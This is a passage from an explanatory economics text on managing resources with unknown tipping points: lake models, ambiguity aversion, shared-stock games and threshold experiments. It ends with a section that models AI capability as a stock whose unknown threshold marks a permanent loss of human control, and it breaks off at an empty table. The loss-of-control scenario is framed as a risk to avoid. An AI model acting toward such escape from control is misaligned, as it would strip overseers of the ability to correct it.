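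In 2003, Brock and Starrett classified the possible steady states of a well-managed lake, and Wagener showed how Skiba points appear and vanish. As c rises, the clean plan becomes the better one from increasingly murky starting points, until the Skiba point reaches the murky steady state and vanishes. The manager should then restore the lake from any starting point. If c falls far enough, the Skiba point vanishes at the clean steady state, and the manager should let the lake turn murky from any starting point.

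These published results are for a discount rate of 0.03. The results for b = 0.65 and b = 0.8 come from *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (Koutsimpela and Loulakis, 2023).

| b | c | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.5 | Skiba point at about 0.85, with steady states at 0.35 and 1.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Skiba point, with steady states at 0.39 and 1.58 |
| 0.6 | 1 | One steady state, at 0.35 |
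| 0.65 | 0.5 | Skiba point |
| 0.65 | 1 | No Skiba point |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | One steady state, murky |

At b = 0.65, the lake has no tipping points, since b is just above 3√3/8. It still has a Skiba point when c is 0.5, so the best policy can depend on the starting state even in a lake that responds smoothly to every constant loading.

A higher discount rate r favours the murky state. With b = 0.6 and c = 1, Mäler and colleagues find a single steady state only when r is below about 0.1. *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields in the shallow lake model* (Kiseleva and Wagener, 2009) shows that when r is high, raising c in the same proportion offsets a further increase in r. This is because r then outweighs k in the steady-state condition, so doubling both r and c leaves the later harm almost unchanged.

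High discount rates can also replace the Skiba point with a steady state that the lake moves away from on either side. The best loading then changes gradually with the starting level instead of jumping. Wagener notes that a manager who starts close to such a point should keep the loading near its steady level for a long time, which in effect postpones the choice between a clean and a murky lake.

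These discount rates are per unit of the model's time, whose length in years depends on how fast the lake recycles phosphorus. If one unit lasts ten years, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year becomes about 0.3. With b = 0.6 and c = 1, the only steady state is then a murky one at about 1.5, compared with a clean one at 0.35 if a unit lasts one year. Keeping a lake that recycles phosphorus slowly clean is therefore worthwhile only if c is much higher or the manager is more patient.

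### Random shocks

Koutsimpela and Loulakis add noise to the lake model by letting the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus vary at random. The best loading then changes smoothly with the phosphorus level, and there is no longer a Skiba point at which two policies are equally good. Instead, a certain phosphorus level separates two ranges in which the lake tends to linger. Even under the best policy, random variation eventually carries a clean lake past this level, and it can also bring the lake back. The manager's initial choice therefore matters less in the long run than it does without noise.

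In 1,000 simulated changes from clean to murky, the waiting times closely followed an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard rate. A lake with a feedback threshold and random weather can therefore appear to its manager to follow the hazard-rate model.

The hazard depends strongly on the size of the shocks. Koutsimpela and Loulakis (2024), in *Optimal control, viscosity approximation and Arrhenius Law for the shallow lake problem*, prove that when the noise is small, the average wait grows exponentially as the variance shrinks. If the wait is 100 units of time, halving the variance lengthens it to roughly 10,000. They also prove that a best policy exists for all parameter values, including those of some lakes with Skiba points that earlier proofs had left out.

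With b = 0.65 and c = 0.5, a lake with little noise is murky most of the time. A lot of noise makes the lake spend more time at low phosphorus levels, but it also makes extreme pollution more likely. This is partly because the model's shocks are proportional to the phosphorus already in the lake, which lowers the typical level while a few very bad spells keep the average up. The lake might behave differently if storms washed in phosphorus regardless of its current state.

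These managers know how large the shocks are and trust their equation. If they doubted it, they might use robust control, a method for finding policies that work tolerably well even when the model is wrong.

### Real lakes

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock classified lakes by how they respond when less phosphorus flows in. Reversible lakes recover immediately and in proportion to the cut, hysteretic lakes need a disproportionately large cut for a time, and irreversible lakes need some other kind of treatment. Classifying a particular lake requires estimating b, and Mäler and colleagues say that estimates of the model's parameters vary considerably between lakes. A modest error could put a lake in the wrong class, since cutting phosphorus can restore a lake with a b of 0.52 but not one with a b of 0.49.

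Lake Mendota in Wisconsin is one of the best-studied cases. Gromov and Upmann describe simulations by Carpenter that also track the phosphorus stored in the surrounding soil and in the lake bed. The lake could recover, but perhaps not within a human lifetime unless farmers substantially changed how they manage the soil. Carpenter and Richard Lathrop later used 30 years of records from the lake to estimate a probability distribution for its threshold rather than a single value. A manager could use such a distribution as her F(Q).

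In a 2006 study, Lars Hein looked for the cheapest way to return the four largest lakes in the De Wieden wetland in the Netherlands to clear water. According to Gromov and Upmann, he found that it was to cut the phosphorus inflow by three tonnes a year and remove many of the fish that feed on the lake bed. This would cost about €5 million a year, while the benefits would be at least €0.75 million. Unless the true benefits are nearly seven times that minimum, it is better to leave the lakes murky than to restore them, even if it would have been worth paying to keep them clear in the first place.

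## When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

Carpenter and Lathrop could estimate a distribution for Lake Mendota's threshold because they had 30 years of records. For most thresholds nobody has such data. A manager who consults two experts may get two different distributions, known as priors, and have no good way to choose between them. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, to distinguish it from ordinary risk, where the probabilities are known.

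She could give each expert a weight, average the two distributions and carry on as before. But she may prefer a plan that does tolerably well whichever expert is right, even if it does worse on average.

### Two experts, three rules

In the earlier worked example, the next unit of stock brings a gain of 10 − Q and crossing the threshold causes a loss of 50. Suppose a pessimist thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and an optimist thinks anywhere from 0 to 40. A manager who starts at zero would stop at 2.93 if she believed the pessimist and at 8.42 if she believed the optimist. If she gave them equal weight, her threshold hazard would be 1/(16 − Q) up to a stock of 10, and she would stop at 5.32.

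Let W₁(Q) be the expected net gain from planning to stop at Q by the pessimist's probabilities, and W₂(Q) the same by the optimist's. Under maxmin expected utility, she chooses the Q that maximises

min[W₁(Q), W₂(Q)].

Roseta-Palma and Xepapadeas (2004), in *Robust Control in Water Management*, trace this rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler, who derived it in 1989 from an axiom of uncertainty aversion. In the example, W₁ is the lower figure at every stock, so she follows the pessimist and stops at 2.93, regardless of how credible she finds him.

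Smooth ambiguity aversion keeps the weights. She gives the pessimist a weight μ and maximises

μφ(W₁(Q)) + (1 − μ)φ(W₂(Q)),

where φ is a concave function, so that a loss under the worse theory counts for more than an equal gain under the better one. One choice is φ(W) = −e^(−αW), where α measures her aversion. When α is close to zero, she simply averages the experts, and as α grows without limit, she approaches maxmin. With equal weights and an α of 0.1, she stops at 3.56.

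The third rule, robust control, comes from engineering, and Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics. The manager starts from a single reference model and imagines an opponent who alters its probabilities to hurt her. (*An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025), which applies the method to climate policy, has a "malevolent player".) The opponent must either stay within a fixed distance of the reference model or pay a penalty for moving away from it. In the penalty version, she solves

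max over plans, min over P, of E_P[net gain] + θR(P).

P stands for the altered probabilities. R(P) is their entropy relative to the reference model, which measures how easily the two could be told apart with data. A low θ means a small penalty for distorting the probabilities, and represents a manager who is more fearful that the reference model is wrong.

Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, give the penalty for distorting the chance of a sudden event. Applied to the threshold, it means that multiplying the hazard by G costs the opponent θh(1 − G + G ln G) per unit of stock. At the stopping point the opponent's best choice is G = e^(D/θ), and she stops where

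g(Q) = h(Q) × θ(e^(D/θ) − 1).

The rule is the same as before, but with a larger damage. If her reference model is the average of the two experts' estimates, the loss of 50 counts as 65 when θ is 100 and as 86 when θ is 50.

| Rule | She stops at | Net gain if the pessimist is right | Net gain if the optimist is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the optimist | 8.42 | −8.9 | 34.3 |
| Average the experts | 5.32 | 3.3 | 30.1 |
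| Robust control, θ = 100 | 4.41 | 5.5 | 27.1 |
| Smooth aversion, α = 0.1 | 3.56 | 6.6 | 23.6 |
| Robust control, θ = 50 | 3.26 | 6.8 | 22.2 |
| Maxmin | 2.93 | 6.9 | 20.5 |

The first steps back provide most of the protection. By going from 5.32 to 3.56, she gains 3.3 if the pessimist is right and loses 6.5 if the optimist is right. By taking the last step, from 3.56 to 2.93, she gains only 0.3 more in the first case and loses another 3.1 in the second, which is hard to justify unless she is nearly sure the pessimist is right.

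If the opponent may change only the weights on the two experts, robust control with a θ of 10 leads to exactly the same plan as smooth aversion with an α of 0.1. The plans in the table differ because the robust manager also guards against hazards that neither expert believes in.

Some planners instead minimise regret, the shortfall from what they would have gained had they known which theory was right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares structurally different models of the climate and the economy, and finds that a regret-averse planner cuts emissions faster than one who averages the models. In the two-expert example, however, the plan with the smallest possible regret stops at 5.43, slightly further than the averaging plan, because the planner would also regret stopping too early.

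### Small risks and large ones

Ambiguity aversion doesn't always increase the value of reducing a risk. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) separate its effect on the value of making a tipping point less likely from its effect on the value of being better placed if one occurs.

The first effect depends on p, the chance that the event happens in the coming period. With the exponential φ, aversion multiplies the value of a small reduction in p by

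(e^k − 1) / (k[1 + p(e^k − 1)]),

where k is α times the loss from the event. If k is 1, the multiplier is 1.72 when p is tiny. It falls to 1 when p is about 42 per cent, and to 0.72 when p is 80 per cent. When the event is that likely, the manager worries mostly about the state in which it happens anyway, and whatever she spent on prevention makes that state worse. She would rather keep the money for afterwards.

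In the worked example, the manager moves in tiny steps, so p stays close to zero and aversion always makes her stop sooner. If she could only move in large jumps, aversion might make her stop later.

The second effect can also raise or lower the carbon tax. A tonne of carbon usually does more harm after a tipping point than before, and aversion puts more weight on that harm. But aversion also puts less weight on the harm the same tonne does if nothing tips. In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, this reduction in weight is often the larger influence, which by itself would lower the tax.

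### How much it adds to a carbon price

Lemoine and Traeger run their model on a version of DICE. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C. Crossing it either makes the climate more sensitive to carbon or keeps carbon in the air longer. The best carbon tax in 2015 is about $10 a tonne of CO₂ if no tipping is possible, and about $14 with the strongest tipping point.

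They then raise aversion to the threshold's uncertainty from neutral to a level they call extreme (a coefficient of 100, where 2 is neutral). For the middle version of the tipping point that strengthens warming, this adds 6 per cent to the tax in 2015 and 12 per cent in 2050. Peak warming changes by less than 0.2°C. The published paper, *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), also reports only a small increase.

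In this model, the planner's beliefs about the threshold affect the optimal tax more than her aversion to ambiguity does. When the highest possible threshold is 3°C instead of 4.27°C, the tax for the strong tipping points reaches $16.50 even without ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity aversion adds little because its effect grows with the size of the loss, and the economy in this model survives tipping.

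Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, reports much larger figures. Knightian uncertainty about tipping points adds between 12 and 50 per cent to the social cost of carbon, and discovering the tipping point early reduces this premium by only 9 per cent. But Titton's comparison is with a planner who has complete information, whereas Lemoine and Traeger's neutral planner already faces an unknown threshold. Some of Titton's premium may therefore come from ordinary uncertainty about where the threshold is.

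Barnett and colleagues use robust control. Their planner chooses emissions, ordinary investment and spending on research into a fully green technology. She is unsure how much warming each tonne of emissions causes (the paper uses 144 climate models), when the research will succeed, and how bad damages will become at high temperatures. She learns how bad the damages will be only at some point between 1.5 and 2.5°C of warming.

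| | No aversion | Less averse (θ = 0.1) | More averse (θ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Social cost of global warming (no aversion = 100) | 100 | 173 | 342 |
| Research spending (% of output) | 0.63 | 1.44 | 3.34 |

The estimated cost of warming more than triples, but emissions fall by only 9 per cent, while research spending rises fivefold. The planner's caution therefore shows mostly in her research spending. Doubt about the technology matters most. Doubt about the climate models alone has almost no effect, partly because even the more averse planner's worst case raises the average warming per tonne by only 5 per cent.

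*Temperature targets* applies robust control to a model with randomly arriving climate disasters and a 1.5°C limit. In this model, deep uncertainty justifies stronger action now than ordinary risk would, but weaker action later.

### Water, pollution and lakes

Precaution against one danger can increase another. Roseta-Palma and Xepapadeas start with a farmer who decides how much river water to take before he knows how much rain will fall. In his worst case, less rain falls than his model predicts, so he takes exactly enough extra river water to cover that shortfall.

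When the water comes from a reservoir, the manager also has to worry about emptying it. In the simulation, robust control makes him save water when rainfall is low and use more when it is high. By the paper's formulas, with 1,000 units in store, the most cautious manager considered uses about 3 per cent less than an unworried one when rainfall is 500, and about 9 per cent more when it is 2,000.

Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2011), in *Pollution Control with Uncertain Stock Dynamics*, find a similar result when society can protect itself against damage as well as cut emissions. More uncertainty always justifies more spending on protection. But if protection is cheap and responds strongly to uncertainty, it can replace emission cuts, and the best policy then allows more emissions as uncertainty grows. They consider such a reversal very unlikely in a model calibrated to climate change. Athanassoglou's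 (2011) slides on the same work, *When, and how, to be precautious*, describe the pollution problem as reversible, so the result doesn't directly cover an irreversible collapse.

A related method for lakes identifies policies that keep the lake within acceptable limits under every model considered, without using any measure of welfare. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies this "guaranteed viability" approach to phosphorus in Lake Bourget, France. Its example is a hypothetical committee of farmers, local representatives and tourism managers who may disagree about the parameters or even the equations.

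The shallow-lake model illustrates how much such a guarantee restricts the loading. If b, the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, is 0.6, a clean lake tips when the loading passes 0.102. If b is 0.55, it tips at 0.083. A committee that can't agree on which value is right has to keep the loading 18 per cent below the first threshold to be sure of a clear lake. This is probably worthwhile if the murky state would last for decades, and the members don't have to agree on b.

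### Which worst case?

Planning for the worst requires defining the worst case. Suppose the manager has just brought the stock to 4, and any event comes after a delay, so the loss of 50 is equivalent to losing 40 today. One theory puts the threshold immediately ahead. If that is the worst case she considers, she stays at 4.

Under a more pessimistic theory, she has already crossed the threshold. She then loses 40 whatever she does, but gains 18 by going on to the no-event target of 10. If she allows for both theories and follows maxmin, she goes to 10, because staying at 4 could leave her with a loss of 40, while going to 10 limits the loss to 22 under either theory. Adding the more pessimistic theory to her set therefore makes her abandon all precaution.

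Smooth aversion has the same effect if it is strong enough. Suppose she thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that she has already crossed the threshold. With an α of 0.1 she stays at 4, but with an α of 0.2 she goes to 10. More aversion makes her less careful because she gives more weight to the case in which she has already crossed and care is useless.

If the damage grows with the stock, the manager should reduce the stock under the same pessimistic theory. In the earlier example with a damage of 5 per unit, a manager who was sure the event was coming aimed for a stock of 6, so she would reduce it from 8 to 6.

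The worst case may also be that nothing the planner does affects the danger. When an uncontrollable event would ruin an aquifer, that lack of control was a reason to pump beyond the no-event target. A pessimistic worst case can also discourage research. In a simplified version of Barnett and colleagues' model, where only the date of the green technology is in doubt, research spending rises from 0.75 per cent of output to about 2.9 per cent as aversion grows, then falls to 1.55 per cent at the highest level they report. Success comes later in the worst case, which makes research look less useful. But success would also remove a large source of doubt, which matters more to a more averse planner. The delay outweighs this benefit only when aversion is very strong.

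Central bankers faced this problem earlier, and the policy advice depended on how the uncertainty was modelled. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) recounts that William Brainard's work on uncertain policy effects supported a weaker response than a confident policymaker would choose, while robust control tended to lead to a stronger one.

### Who chooses the set?

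The most common complaint about maxmin is that its answer depends on which experts are consulted. In the two-expert example, suppose the pessimist thinks the threshold lies between 0 and 5 instead of 0 and 10. Under maxmin, the manager then never leaves zero. If she instead averaged the experts' views and gave his a weight of 1 per cent, she would go to 8.42, just as she would without him.

Smooth aversion softens this, since an expert with little credibility gets little weight, but with enough aversion the weights stop mattering. Van der Ploeg (2017) shows this for a planner who is unsure whether to believe climate scientists or climate deniers. The more probable she thinks it is that the deniers are right, the more warming she accepts, from 3.4 up to 7 degrees. As her aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, that probability stops affecting her decision.

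Robust control leaves the choice implicit in the reference model and the penalty. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Levin and Williams warned in 2003 that robustness around one reference model "may be somewhat illusory", because policymakers face much wider uncertainty. If a lake manager's reference model has no threshold, considering small distortions of that model is little help.

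Barnett and colleagues offer a partial answer by calculating the worst case and examining it. In their reference model, the green technology has a 60 per cent chance of arriving before the news about damages. In the more averse planner's worst case, that chance is 22 per cent. Readers can judge whether this is prudent or too cautious, which they can't do from a penalty of 0.05 alone. The check is useful, though it won't reveal a theory that everyone has left out.

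### Does it freeze everything?

With a θ of 25, the robust manager in the example treats the loss of 50 as 160 and practically never leaves zero, even though both experts would have gone further. Critics of the precautionary principle have this sort of result in mind when they say the principle forbids everything.

Doubt about the probabilities does sometimes lead to inaction. *Robust Ergodic Control of Jump-Diffusion Systems under Drift and Intensity Uncertainty* (2026) studies a regulator who pays to push a randomly moving quantity back when it strays too far. Depending on its source, the doubt may widen the range in which she does nothing, but it may also shift or skew that range.

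How ambiguity aversion affects a manager's choice depends on what happens if she does nothing. It keeps her from raising a stock that would otherwise stay constant, but it makes her intervene when pollution would otherwise accumulate, as it does Barnett and colleagues' planner. Staying put can be the right choice. With a loss of 200 and a threshold anywhere from 0 to 20, even a manager with no aversion to ambiguity stayed at zero.

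### Plans that she won't carry out

A manager who trusts her probabilities can write down her whole plan on the first day, because she will have no reason to change it as long as she survives. Under maxmin, she may want to change the plan after surviving.

Suppose the manager can move from 0 to 5, for a gain of 37.5, and then from 5 to 10, for another 12.5. She collects each gain only if that step doesn't cross the threshold. Crossing it causes a loss of 50 and rules out any further step. One expert sees a 40 per cent chance that the threshold lies in the first step and no chance that it lies in the second. The other sees no chance that it lies in the first and a 30 per cent chance that it lies in the second.

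| Plan made at zero | Value by the first expert | Value by the second expert | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at 5 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| Go to 10 | 10 | 31.25 | 10 |

She plans to go to 10. At the start, the first expert's theory is her worst case, and under that theory the second step is safe and brings extra gain. But once she reaches 5, she has passed the danger he predicted. The second expert's theory is now the worst case, and under that theory another step loses 6.25 on average. So she stops at 5, the plan she rejected at the start.

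Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's "recursive multiple-priors" model of 2003 removes the conflict by enlarging the set of priors. To be consistent, she must also consider a theory that neither expert believes, which combines the first expert's risk in the first step with the second expert's risk in the second step. Going to 10 is then worth −1.25 in the worst case, so she plans from the start to stop at 5, and does.

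Roseta-Palma and Xepapadeas report that their robust-control problem has a consistent solution, and Lemoine and Traeger also get consistency by applying their aversion period by period. A manager who doesn't want the extra theory in her set could instead bind herself to the original plan, but she would then have to take the second step when, by her own rule, she would prefer not to.

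## Several users of one stock

A single manager who triggers the event bears the whole loss, so she takes all of it into account. But many resources have several users, none of whom controls the others. Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds?*, gives the example of whale-watching operators. The whales tolerate the present number of boat trips but may leave the area if trips exceed some unknown number. An operator who adds a trip keeps the fare but shares the loss with the other operators if the whales leave.

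*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017), the published version of the paper, models such users. Their resource refills completely every year, but if total use in any year exceeds a fixed threshold, it yields nothing from then on. Nothing accumulates in this model, so Q stands for total yearly use.

### One step or none

Suppose first that a reservoir has one owner. It refills to 100 units a year, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and a use of 20 has proved safe. The owner's yearly benefit u is the square root of what she uses, and she values next year's benefit at β = 0.95 times this year's. If she raises her use from Q to x and keeps it there, her plan is worth

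u(x) + [β/(1 − β)] × [1 − F(x)]/[1 − F(Q)] × u(x).

The first term is this year's benefit, which she gets even if she crosses the threshold. The second is the benefit of all later years, multiplied by the chance that x is safe given that Q is safe. The best x is 34.7, and that plan is worth 97.2, compared with 89.4 for staying at 20.

She could instead go to 27.5 this year and to 34.7 next year, but this would make her no safer. Her chance of surviving the first step is 72.5/80 and her chance of surviving the second is 65.3/72.5, which multiply to 65.3/80, the same as for a single step. Splitting the step postpones the collapse by a year if the threshold lies between 27.5 and 34.7, but it also postpones the higher use. The two-step plan is worth 97.1, slightly less than the single step.

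Diekert proves that one step is always better than several smaller ones. Suppose it is worth it for a user to go from 27.5 to 34.7 once she knows that 27.5 is safe. Going on to 34.7 is worth even more before she knows, because the first part of the step may already have ruined the reservoir, in which case going further does no more harm. If she doesn't want to take a step this year, she won't want to next year either, because she learns nothing by waiting.

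The argument holds only if the loss doesn't depend on how far she overshoots the threshold. If a larger overshoot does enough extra damage, she should approach in several small steps.

She also experiments less when the amount she can already use safely is larger, because she gains less from another unit and has more to lose. If that amount is 0, she would raise her use by 35.1. At 20 she would raise it by 14.7 and at 30 by 4.6, and above 34.5 she would not raise it at all.

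### Sharing the loss but not the gain

Suppose ten users share the reservoir equally and use 35 in total. As a group they should stop there, because one more unit would bring them 5.35 over the years but cause an expected loss of 5.47. But a user who takes that unit for herself gets all of it this year and a tenth of it in later years, when everyone shares the higher safe level. This is worth 0.78 to her, and her share of the expected loss is only 0.55, so she takes it.

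She also ignores what the other nine gain if the higher level proves safe. This could lead to too little experimenting, but with square-root benefits Diekert finds that any experiment is too large and that its size grows with the number of users. The next table applies his formulas to the reservoir.

| Users | Level at which they stop experimenting | Total use after a step from 20 | Chance of collapse |
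|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5 | 34.7 | 18% |
| 10 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 34% |
| 30 | 56.3 | 75.4 | 69% |
| 50 | 64.5 | 100 | 100% |

If the users could make a binding agreement, they would do best to choose a total of 34.7, however many of them there were.

The danger can restrain users even without an agreement. If ten users have safely used 45 units in the past, none of them wants to take more as long as the others don't. A single owner would also stay at 45. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can gain by changing her plan alone. Ten users who start from 20 units take too large a risk by moving to 47.4, but if they survive the step, they stay there, which is by then best for the group.

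### When they collapse it together

Fifty users who start from 20 use everything in the first year. They wouldn't do this if they knew the threshold was at 20. Each would then get 0.4 units a year, with benefits worth 12.6, while a user who emptied the reservoir would get 80.4 units once, worth only 9.0. Barrett found in 2013 that countries can likewise sustain a climate treaty if they know where the threshold is and gain enough by avoiding it. When the threshold is unknown, no single unit is certain to cause the collapse, and each of the fifty users bears only a fiftieth of the risk she adds.

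Impatient users also show less restraint. If ten users valued next year's benefit at 80 per cent of this year's instead of 95 per cent, they would stop experimenting at about 64 instead of 43.

The users can also destroy a resource that they would all prefer to keep. A user who expects everyone else to take as much as possible should do the same, because the reservoir would be lost whatever she did. This second equilibrium exists at every starting level, and the model doesn't determine which of the two will occur. In an example with ten fairly impatient users, Diekert calculates that for a wide range of starting levels, a user should be cautious even if she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that all the others will take as much as possible.

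Users could do better by threatening to empty the reservoir if anyone takes too large a step. This threat could hold them to the single owner's plan, but only if they believed the others would carry it out. Once someone had taken too large a step, none of the users would want to empty the reservoir.

The threat of collapse is also less effective if the resource doesn't refill. In a mine that several firms share, for example, too much extraction in one year may bring down the shafts. The danger can make the firms extract less at first, but once they would stay below the safe amount even without the danger, they compete for the remaining ore as if there were no threshold.

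### When whoever crosses pays

Chen (2020), in *A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold*, studies the opposite case, in which a player who crosses the threshold suffers a costly breakdown and drops out alone. All the players face the same unknown threshold. For example, several firms might each save money by cutting maintenance, without knowing the level of spending at which their equipment fails.

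Each firm would now like another to try the cut first. Suppose a cut is worth 10 to a firm if it is safe, but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a breakdown that costs the firm 50. A firm that tries it has an expected gain of 8.5 − 7.5 = 1. If another firm tries it first, the firm that waited can copy a success and avoid a failure, so its expected gain is 8.5. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a firm would rather wait 40 years for another to try the cut than try it now.

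Chen finds that the players lower their spending gradually, and more slowly when there are more of them. In Diekert's example, the steps are larger when there are more users. The results differ because Diekert's users keep most of the immediate gain and share the loss, while Chen's players bear the loss alone and share what they learn. If a breakdown also harms the other players, both effects are present.

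### Ten students and 150 poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of an unknown threshold on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played once, in groups of ten, for real money. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips, ten priced at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The students also received €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody would lose money overall.

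Before buying, they proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. If the required number was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel set it afterwards, with every number in the range equally likely.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added three narrower ranges and 300 students. The table combines the two experiments, with ten groups in each row.

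| Chips needed | Loss per student | Average bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 154 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 117 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 113 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 |

When the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to succeed had a 30 to 80 per cent chance. With a range of 140 to 160 or 135 to 165, no group reached even the lowest possible threshold.

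When the students knew that the threshold was 150 and how large the loss would be, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but only 18 per cent did when they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. In a questionnaire afterwards, students who had faced the wider ranges said they had made their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

### Why the threshold matters more than the damage

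When exactly 150 chips are needed and the others have bought 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Every chip also pays her 5 cents, so she gets back 20 cents for a €1 chip and doesn't buy it. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so a single manager of all ten accounts would buy all 200 chips, while self-interested players would buy none.

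A chip is worth its price to the buyer only if €15 divided by the width of the range is at least 95 cents, so the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg chose their ranges to test this prediction. As predicted, groups did far better with a range of 10 than with a range of 20. They still bought some chips with the wider ranges, partly because the first ten were so cheap.

Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. A loss that may be anything from €10 to €20 is still €15 on average, and whether it happens still depends on the 150th chip. Even if the loss were certain to be €10, a student would save only €5.25 by withholding her fair share of 15 chips.

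The same spread of probability over many possible thresholds could justify a single manager taking less precaution. It has a further effect when several users share the stock, because each considers only her own loss, not everyone's, when weighing the small fall in risk.

### A repeated game with a warning

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 240 people at an Australian university. The participants played in groups of six over ten rounds, so they could see whether the others kept their pledges. Each had $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common account. If the final total was below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of what they had left. In two of the four versions, the players learned halfway through that the range of possible thresholds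 had narrowed.

| What the players knew | Best total for the group | Average total paid | Groups of ten that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $120 | $119 | 9 |
| $0 to $240 | $107 | $101 | 3 |
| $0 to $240, later $84 to $156 | $156 | $109 | 4 |
| $0 to $240, later $108 to $132 | $132 | $124 | 7 |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions. It also seemed to help groups reach $120, but with only ten groups per version, the difference between three groups reaching it and seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning paid the $132 that would have made them safe.

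Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation. Their second row is weak evidence for this. With a threshold between $0 and $240, the best plan for the group was to pay $107 and accept a 56 per cent chance of the loss. The groups paid almost that much, although under the paper's own model self-interested players would have paid about $11. A single manager would also have paid less than with a known threshold, which accounts for most of the difference between these groups and those that knew the threshold. The third row shows a clearer failure to cooperate, since the groups paid $47 less than would have been best.

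### Harvesting from a shared stock

In other experiments, players harvest from a resource instead of paying to prevent a loss. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) reviews several of these, including some that Crépin and Lindahl ran. In one by Lindahl, Crépin and Caroline Schill, the stock regrows between rounds, but much more slowly once it falls below a threshold. Groups that faced a known threshold overharvested less than groups whose stock had no threshold. The researchers think the threat made players communicate more effectively, which game theory hadn't predicted.

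Schill and colleagues then told groups that the threshold existed with a probability of 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent. Players were more likely to agree early on a common plan only when the threshold was certain or almost certain. But when Schill and Juan Rocha ran a simpler version with small-scale fishers, groups that were uncertain about the threshold tended to keep more fish in the stock. Differences between communities seemed to weaken or remove this effect.

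These results are less consistent than those with poker chips. One possible reason is that the players could talk freely. In similar games without communication, groups found it hard to keep the stock high. How much players know about the odds may also matter. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find better outcomes when groups know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, while others find no significant difference.

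### Students and small stakes

Both students and fishers have played these games. Li and colleagues report that groups of fishers in Thailand were more likely to agree to cooperate when they faced a possible tipping point, as in the laboratory, though many harvested less than they could have. But a laboratory can't reproduce a catastrophe. The Magdeburg students were anonymous, were all in the same position, and risked €15 that the researchers had just given them. People who could lose their livelihood might be more careful, or they might trust each other less.

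The prediction depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of preventing it, so larger sums alone shouldn't change the prediction. If the loss and the price of a chip both rose a thousandfold, the widest range that allowed cooperation would still be about 16 chips. But with a loss of €95 or more per student, avoiding the catastrophe would have been an equilibrium even with a range of 100 to 200, although buying nothing would have been one too. The experiments therefore don't show that cooperation must fail when the threshold is very uncertain and the catastrophe is far worse than the cost of avoiding it.

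But the condition is demanding, because each player must stand to lose at least the cost of buying every chip in the uncertain range by herself. For a climate threshold, each country would have to prefer paying alone for that whole range of emission cuts over suffering the catastrophe. Few small countries could meet that condition, even those with a lot to lose.

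## AI capability as a stock with a dangerous level

Some economists have begun applying these models to AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds on work by Cropper, Clarke and Reed, Tsur and Zemel, and Polasky and colleagues to ask how fast companies should develop more powerful AI.

For AI, the stock Q is the capability of the most advanced models, and the flow q is how fast developers raise it. The benefit is the value of the models' services minus the cost of research. The threshold is an unknown level of capability at which people would permanently lose control of AI. Treating capability as a single number is a large simplification.

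Developing AI capability costs money now and brings benefits later, whereas pumping an aquifer brings benefits now and raises costs later. The formula for the net gain, g(Q) = u_q + u_Q/r, still holds, but u_q is now negative and u_Q positive. Suppose another unit of capability costs 2 to develop and is then worth 0.3 a year for ever. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the net gain is 6 − 2 = 4. If that unit has a 1 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, developing it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost less than 400. If every further unit has a positive net gain, there is no finite no-event target from which to measure precaution.

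The earlier results then give the following advice.

| Kind of danger | What developers should do |
|---|---|
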